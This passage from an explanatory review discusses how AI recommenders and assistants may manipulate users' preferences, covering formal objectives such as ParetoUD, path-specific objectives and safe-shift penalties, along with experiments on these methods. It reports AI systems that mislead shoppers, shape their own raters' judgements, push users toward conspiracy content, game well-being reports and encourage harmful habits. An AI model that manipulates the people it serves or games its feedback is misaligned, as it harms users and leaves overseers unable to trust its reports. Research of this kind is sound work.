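Because the participants' requirements stayed fixed, the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 shows that the first chatbot had misled people about the products. In ordinary life, a lower rating six months later could also mean that the person's tastes had changed. A rating that stays high could mean that the person likes the product, or that they give too little weight to bad news about it, as someone with confirmation bias would.

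Asking people for their reasons helps, but their answers are also behaviour that someone has to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument for one of them. Using such answers requires what they call *normative assumptions*, such as when to believe what people say and what counts as a mistake. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about each other's errors. (Which of a person's preferences should have authority is a separate question.)

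### Is it acceptable to impose failures?

Biechy and colleagues do not recommend their test for real products. They think 16 consecutive failures would frustrate users and damage their trust, and that fabricating outcomes "should be strictly prohibited". They suggest limiting experiments to low-stakes settings with consenting participants, and using counter-evidence that participants can check.

The failures could also spoil the test by driving users away. If one user in ten left after each failure, 19 per cent would remain after 16 failures. Those who stayed might be unusually patient, and their patience would look like bias in the results.

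Consent makes the experiment more acceptable, but people who know that some failures may be fake have good reason to discount them, so an unbiased participant may behave like a biased one. Real evidence avoids this problem. For example, the music service could show Ben how many ambient tracks he skipped last month and see whether he still wants more of them.

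## Limiting influence and choosing which preferences count

Suppose the music service knew what Ben wanted at every moment and could predict how each track would change him. It would still have to decide whether to satisfy the preferences he had when he signed up, the ones he has now or the ones he will have next year.

Carroll and colleagues, who proposed the DR-MDP, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. If Alice means both requests, the assistant cannot work out which one to follow by learning more about her preferences.

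### Why full knowledge leaves a choice

Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every version of the person that could arise. To check this, we let each cognitive state θ judge the whole period, including the steps when the person will be in some other state:

EU_θ(π) = expected value of R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … under policy π.

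If one policy has the highest EU_θ for every θ, all versions of the person agree on it and the system can follow it. Bob's versions disagree. The original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy-theorist Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops being one.

A designer can decide which preferences count by choosing a rule U that gives every possible history a score. Carroll and colleagues prove that this turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, where the state is the whole history so far and the reward is zero until the last step, when the system receives U. Any choice between versions of a person can therefore be written into the MDP, but the designer can't derive that choice from the mathematics. For example, any rule that uses only the numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike.

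Perhaps a single "true" reward function lies behind all the versions, such as what the person would want if they were calm, impartial and fully informed. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find it. One way would be to correct people's feedback for every bias, which runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. The other would be to put the person into an ideal state of mind, which nobody can reach.

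### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Who judges step t | Reason for using it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at step t | They are the one living through it | Rewards turning people into easier judges |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Hindsight is better informed | The system can shape the only judge |
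| Initial reward | The person at the start | Later changes in the judge don't count | Locks in early views, and can make the person unhappy |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been at step t under inaction | Allows for change that happens anyway | Gives up on improving the natural course, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at step t, but preferences must develop as they would under inaction | Rules out influence | Often leaves little except inaction |
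| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The system gains nothing from later changes | Still favours clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Some judgements seem more trustworthy | The designer has to justify the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each comparing the policy with inaction | No version loses | Often leaves only inaction |

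Final reward limits the system's influence the least. With Bob, it favours conspiracy theories even at a horizon of one step, because he judges that step after it has made him a conspiracy theorist. Ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, since raters judge a reply after reading it and a persuasive reply can influence its own score.

Initial reward has the opposite fault, which Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he changes his mind. Retraining may not help, because the locked-in Bob will ask for the same again. They also imagine a robot that helps someone play a cooking game. The player starts out caring only about serving soup, but would come to enjoy handling onions after trying it. A robot that optimizes for the initial preference has an incentive to stop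 the player from putting an onion in a pot.

The clickbait example shows that optimizing initial reward can also harm the person it is meant to serve. A system that always uses the trusting reader's preferences shows clickbait for all ten days, which that reader would give 80 points. But the real reader becomes disillusioned after the first day and gives the ten days only 26 points, about half of what news would have earned.

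### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a character named Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

Carroll and colleagues score each step of the unhappy poet's life at −10. To complete the example, suppose that the ambitious Derek scores a day as a poet at 10 and that an ordinary day scores 0. Encouraging Derek makes him a poet the next day, and if the encouragement stops, he returns to his old life and ambition. If he is encouraged for ten days, he spends nine of them as a poet.

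| Assistant's policy | Total according to the ambitious Derek | Total of Derek's scores as he lives each day |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 0 | 0 |
| Constant encouragement | 90 | −90 |

An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences therefore makes him miserable. It also changes those preferences, even though the objective doesn't reward the change, because the life Derek wants when he is ambitious destroys his ambition. Natural-shift reward gives the same result, since Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone. Under final reward, the assistant encourages him for nine days and stops on the tenth, so that he is ambitious again when his final preferences are used to judge the outcome.

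One could reply that a hard vocation may be worth more than contentment. Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to encourage Derek, but accept that readers may disagree with such judgements. The next table shows what they found each objective would favour in four examples. It leaves out privileged reward because the result depends on which version the designer picks.

| Objective | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Push Derek into poetry? | Show a trusting reader clickbait? | Nudge the tired Diana? |
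|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No | Only at the last step | Yes |
| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No | Yes |
| Initial | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural-shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time | No | No | No | No |
| Myopic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No | No |

The two cautious objectives avoid the clear mistakes, but only by choosing inaction every time, which means giving the news reader ordinary news and leaving Diana on the sofa.

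### What every version would accept

ParetoUD is the proposal of Carroll and colleagues themselves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable*, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

The designer picks a *Pareto efficient* policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The policy may influence the person as long as every version thinks the result is at least as good as inaction.

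The drawback is that every version of a person has a veto, including versions that exist only if the system creates them. Each conspiracy theory leaves the original Bob 110 points worse off than inaction would, so inaction is the only policy that no version of him vetoes. The tired Diana vetoes exercise in the same way. Carroll and colleagues answer that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

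The veto doesn't always protect people either. In another of their examples, which they admit is implausible, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and scores his situation at −1. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he now drinks two. Every version of Charlie thinks two is better than one, so the policy passes the veto. But the anxious Charlie scores his situation at −5, because he worries and still misses his target.

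A softer rule would give each version of the person a weight instead of a veto. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and future selves. With Bob's scores and equal weights, showing a conspiracy theory is worth 0 per step and doing nothing is worth −45. Doing nothing scores higher only if the original Bob gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight. Diana's scores are the same, so anyone who wants the system to nudge her but not Bob must give her initial self less weight than his, and must justify the difference by something other than the scores.

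### Penalising departures from "safe" shifts

Recommender designers have to act before philosophers agree on weights. In an earlier paper (2022), Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers name a few kinds of preference change they are willing to trust, called *safe shifts*, and penalise departures from them.

The method starts with records of what past recommenders showed and what users chose. A neural network estimates each user's preferences from their history, and an assumed *choice model* converts those preferences into a probability of choosing each item. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities fit the recorded choices. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the researchers let it recommend something to a simulated user, sample a choice from the predicted probabilities, add both to the history and repeat.

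They treat two preference shifts as safe. One is no change from the initial preferences. The other is the change that would happen under a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The new system maximises the value of the user's choices as measured by three sets of preferences: the current ones, the initial ones and those that random recommendations would have produced.

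Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 records of ten steps each. They designed users with certain preferences to choose more predictably, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users towards those preferences.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-recommender preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
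| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Long horizon, penalty, trained on the learned user model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement, but users end up choosing things in which their initial selves would see no value. The penalty corrects this but reduces engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the result "slightly lower", but a company might not accept it. The penalised systems were also built to maximise the totals on which they score higher, so those scores show that the method works as designed, not that the designers chose the right shifts to trust.

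The last row matters most in practice, because a company would have to train on a learned model of its users. That model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it dangerously overestimated the total for a long-horizon system trained on it without a penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

Random recommendations are also a doubtful substitute for having no recommender. In the simulation, they too shifted users' preferences, but towards the opposite end of the range from where the unpenalised systems pushed them. If mere exposure affects real people, a random feed would draw them towards whatever is most common in the catalogue. The choice model also has to be roughly right, but choices alone can't reveal how people turn their preferences into actions.

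### Ignoring reward gained by changing the person

A penalty discourages change of any kind. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead remove the system's incentive to cause change. They divide the state into an ordinary part and a *delicate* part. The delicate part, such as a person's political beliefs, is hard for designers to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action.

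The designer picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop after it. To score any other action, the system calculates the return as if the delicate part had developed in that default way:

score of action a = return from a, with the person's preferences as they would have been under the default.

The system gets credit for pleasing the person but none for making them easier to please.

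In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates both paths as if the person were still there, so the short path earns nothing and it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes that have already happened.

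A service can still change a person's preferences when it has no incentive to do so. Ordinary retraining in the two-item example also treats the person's tastes as fixed in its calculation, so the service gets no credit for making the person like A. From an even start, the service still ends up showing only A, and the person comes to prefer it.

Farquhar and colleagues found something similar in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. Over 100 runs, three versions of their method slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But interests kept drifting, as they did even under random recommendations, because the simulated users grow fonder of any topic they see. (Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.) The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions chosen without an incentive to change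 it are unlikely to do harm.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because X's algorithm shifted political views in seven weeks. Nobody has shown that the algorithm had an incentive to shift them. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could happen without an incentive, if the posts that most interest someone with a given world view also radicalise them.

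### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that neither penalties nor path-specific objectives can distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They think a system also needs to know people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. People also care how their preferences change, and may welcome a taste they acquired through study but resent the same taste if it came from advertising.

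They propose predicting how a recommendation would change the user and asking for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. The system could also show users what it believes they like. If it has inferred that someone loves 1970s musicals and they disagree, it can treat the evidence for that preference as an anomaly.

Meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, could provide information that the numbers for Bob and Diana leave out. When she is tired, Diana may dislike the nudge but still want to become someone who exercises, while Bob, before he is influenced, has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't represent such wishes directly, and suggest using a reward function that also scores the change from one cognitive state to another.

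Ashton and Franklin did not test their proposal, and it has two weak points. Consent means little if the system can't predict the change it is describing, and predicting that change is hard because the system must separate Ben's own taste from the effect of the recommendations. The system might also change Ben's meta-preferences first and then obtain genuine consent. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

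### Ratings given later

People can also judge an answer after they have acted on it. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, far fewer buyers had regrets when the chatbot was trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The method depends on the simulation, and they note that a simple query to a model may not capture a process with many stages, such as a course of treatment or a career change.

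*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected delayed ratings from real life instead. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate their conversations with a chatbot on topics such as travel, shopping and homework. If a later email on the same topic shared enough words with a conversation, the person might have acted on the advice, so the extension asked them to rate the conversation again. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

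| Rating | Raised later | Lowered later | Average change on a 5-point scale | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Only the fall in trust has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and with five independent tests, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is about 23 per cent. The p-value of 0.068 for clarity looks odd, because 29 falls and no rises among independent ratings would give a far smaller one. The researchers probably compared averages for each participant, and with eight participants such a test can detect only large effects.

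The interviews are more informative than the p-values. One participant relied on a chatbot when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe and found that it was confusing and made too little food. Both had learned facts about the answers without changing their tastes, and in such cases a later rating is clearly better than an early one. If the answer has changed what the person wants, a later rating has the same fault as final reward, because the system has shaped the person who is judging it.

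Ratings of answers also don't show what has happened to the user. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) want developers to track changes in users over months and use the results in training. For example, a trend in depressive thoughts over many conversations may be a warning, even though a single mention may mean little. They acknowledge that participants drop out of long trials and may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. They also warn that software gives only weak approximations when it infers a person's state of mind from text. Training on such measurements adds another problem, because a system rewarded for users' reported well-being could gain by changing how they report it.

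### Governing how preferences form

Two proposals from 2026 start from the view that AI systems will shape people's preferences whatever designers do. *Constructive Alignment* treats the way preferences develop as something to govern. A system should improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence*: it should not set a person's short-term wants against their goals, identity and values.
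- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should approve of the whole course of events when they look back on it.
- *Bounded influence*: their preferences should not move too far from where a reference policy would have led them.
- *Epistemic integrity*: it should not add to their factual errors.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less sure it is what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

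One constraint can cover a case that another misses. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of his conversion in retrospect, so requiring reflective endorsement does not protect him. Requiring epistemic integrity does protect him if the theories are false, and it still allows nudging Diana to exercise. However, it separates the two cases only by considering whether the theories are true, a fact about the world that the DR-MDP leaves out.

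The bounded-influence constraint still needs much work. It measures the gap at each step between average preferences under the system's policy and those under the reference policy, and it caps the sum of these gaps. A lasting change therefore keeps adding to the sum after the system has stopped influencing anyone. A constant gap of 0.1 would reach a cap of 1 in ten steps. A system that made half its users more left-wing and half more right-wing by the same amount would add nothing to the sum, because the average would not move. The paper contains no experiments and leaves the choice of limits, distance measure and reference policy for later work.

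Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, study the opposite danger, that an assistant holds people to their old values. In their model, the user has values V, the assistant has a picture M of those values, and the user's surroundings favour values E. At each step,

change in M = λ(V − M)  
change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + random exploration.

The assistant updates its picture at rate λ and pulls the user towards that picture with strength α. The user learns from experience at rate w. If E moves steadily by v per step, and we leave out social influence and exploration, the user's values end up trailing E by

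(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with α = 0.2 widens it to 0.5 if it updates slowly, at λ = 0.05, but only to 0.15 if it updates at λ = 0.4. If the assistant never updates, the gap grows indefinitely. People may not notice, because in this model they use the assistant as long as it matches their own values, even if both are out of date.

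This is a good argument against freezing a model of someone's preferences, one of the approximations Farquhar and colleagues allow. But Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that some set of values suits the surroundings best and that people who move towards it are better off. They say they make no ethical claim about this, and that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

### Which methods need a baseline

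Several of these methods compare the person with how they would have been otherwise, and some depend on effects that data may not reveal.

| Method | Comparison it needs | What data may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-shift reward, constrained real-time reward, ParetoUD | Inaction | How the person would have developed, and how each version would judge |
| Safe-shift penalties | Initial preferences and a random recommender | The preferences behind people's choices |
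| Path-specific objectives | A default action or policy | Outcomes that no experiment can produce |
| Consent based on meta-preferences | None | What the recommendation would do to the user |
| Later ratings | None | Whether the person learned something or changed |
| Bounded influence | A reference policy | How preferences would have developed under that policy |

An inaction baseline makes more sense for an assistant that can stay silent than for a feed, although a chatbot's refusal to answer is still a response. Where doing nothing is possible, a randomised experiment can estimate how people's preferences develop on average without the system, if researchers can measure those preferences. It can't show how a particular person's preferences would have developed.

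Path-specific objectives require more than this. To score a month of ambient music, the service has to estimate how Ben would respond after hearing it if his tastes had developed as though he hadn't. No experiment can produce that combination, because Ben either hears the music or doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues state that beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions, which designers can build into a simulator but can't verify in people. They point out that even a poor estimate removes the incentive to change the user's tastes, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the system does. A poor estimate may still lead the system to choose the wrong action.

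### Teachers, therapists and feeds

Having systems avoid influence has a practical advantage, because nobody has to decide which changes are good. The usual objection is that teachers and therapists set out to change people. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* adds the examples of moral education and addiction treatment, and points out that when someone is already addicted, a baseline of no intervention preserves the addiction. For education, it suggests comparing a system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention.

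The reply is a good argument against banning all influence, but it gives less support to a recommender that changes people to earn clicks. A pupil's family knows what the school is trying to do, and an examiner who isn't the teacher can check the result. By contrast, the users of a feed usually haven't agreed to any particular change, and the clicks that measure its success come from the people it has changed.

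Permitting only the influence that people endorse would allow therapy and rule out much of what a feed might do, but it is hard to decide when to ask for their endorsement. People asked beforehand have to judge a life they haven't lived, as Derek does when he longs to be a poet. If they are asked afterwards, the system has already changed the preferences they use to judge its influence.

Governing how preferences form avoids relying on a single moment of consent, but somebody has to set the limits. A company that decides how coherent its users' desires should be, or which of their beliefs count as errors, has considerable power over them and profits from some of those decisions. *Constructive Alignment* recommends stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so that a persistent, personalised assistant needs stronger guarantees than a tool with brief and limited effects. A helpful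 purpose is not enough of a guarantee, since the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings in a therapy setting learned to encourage its users' harmful habits.
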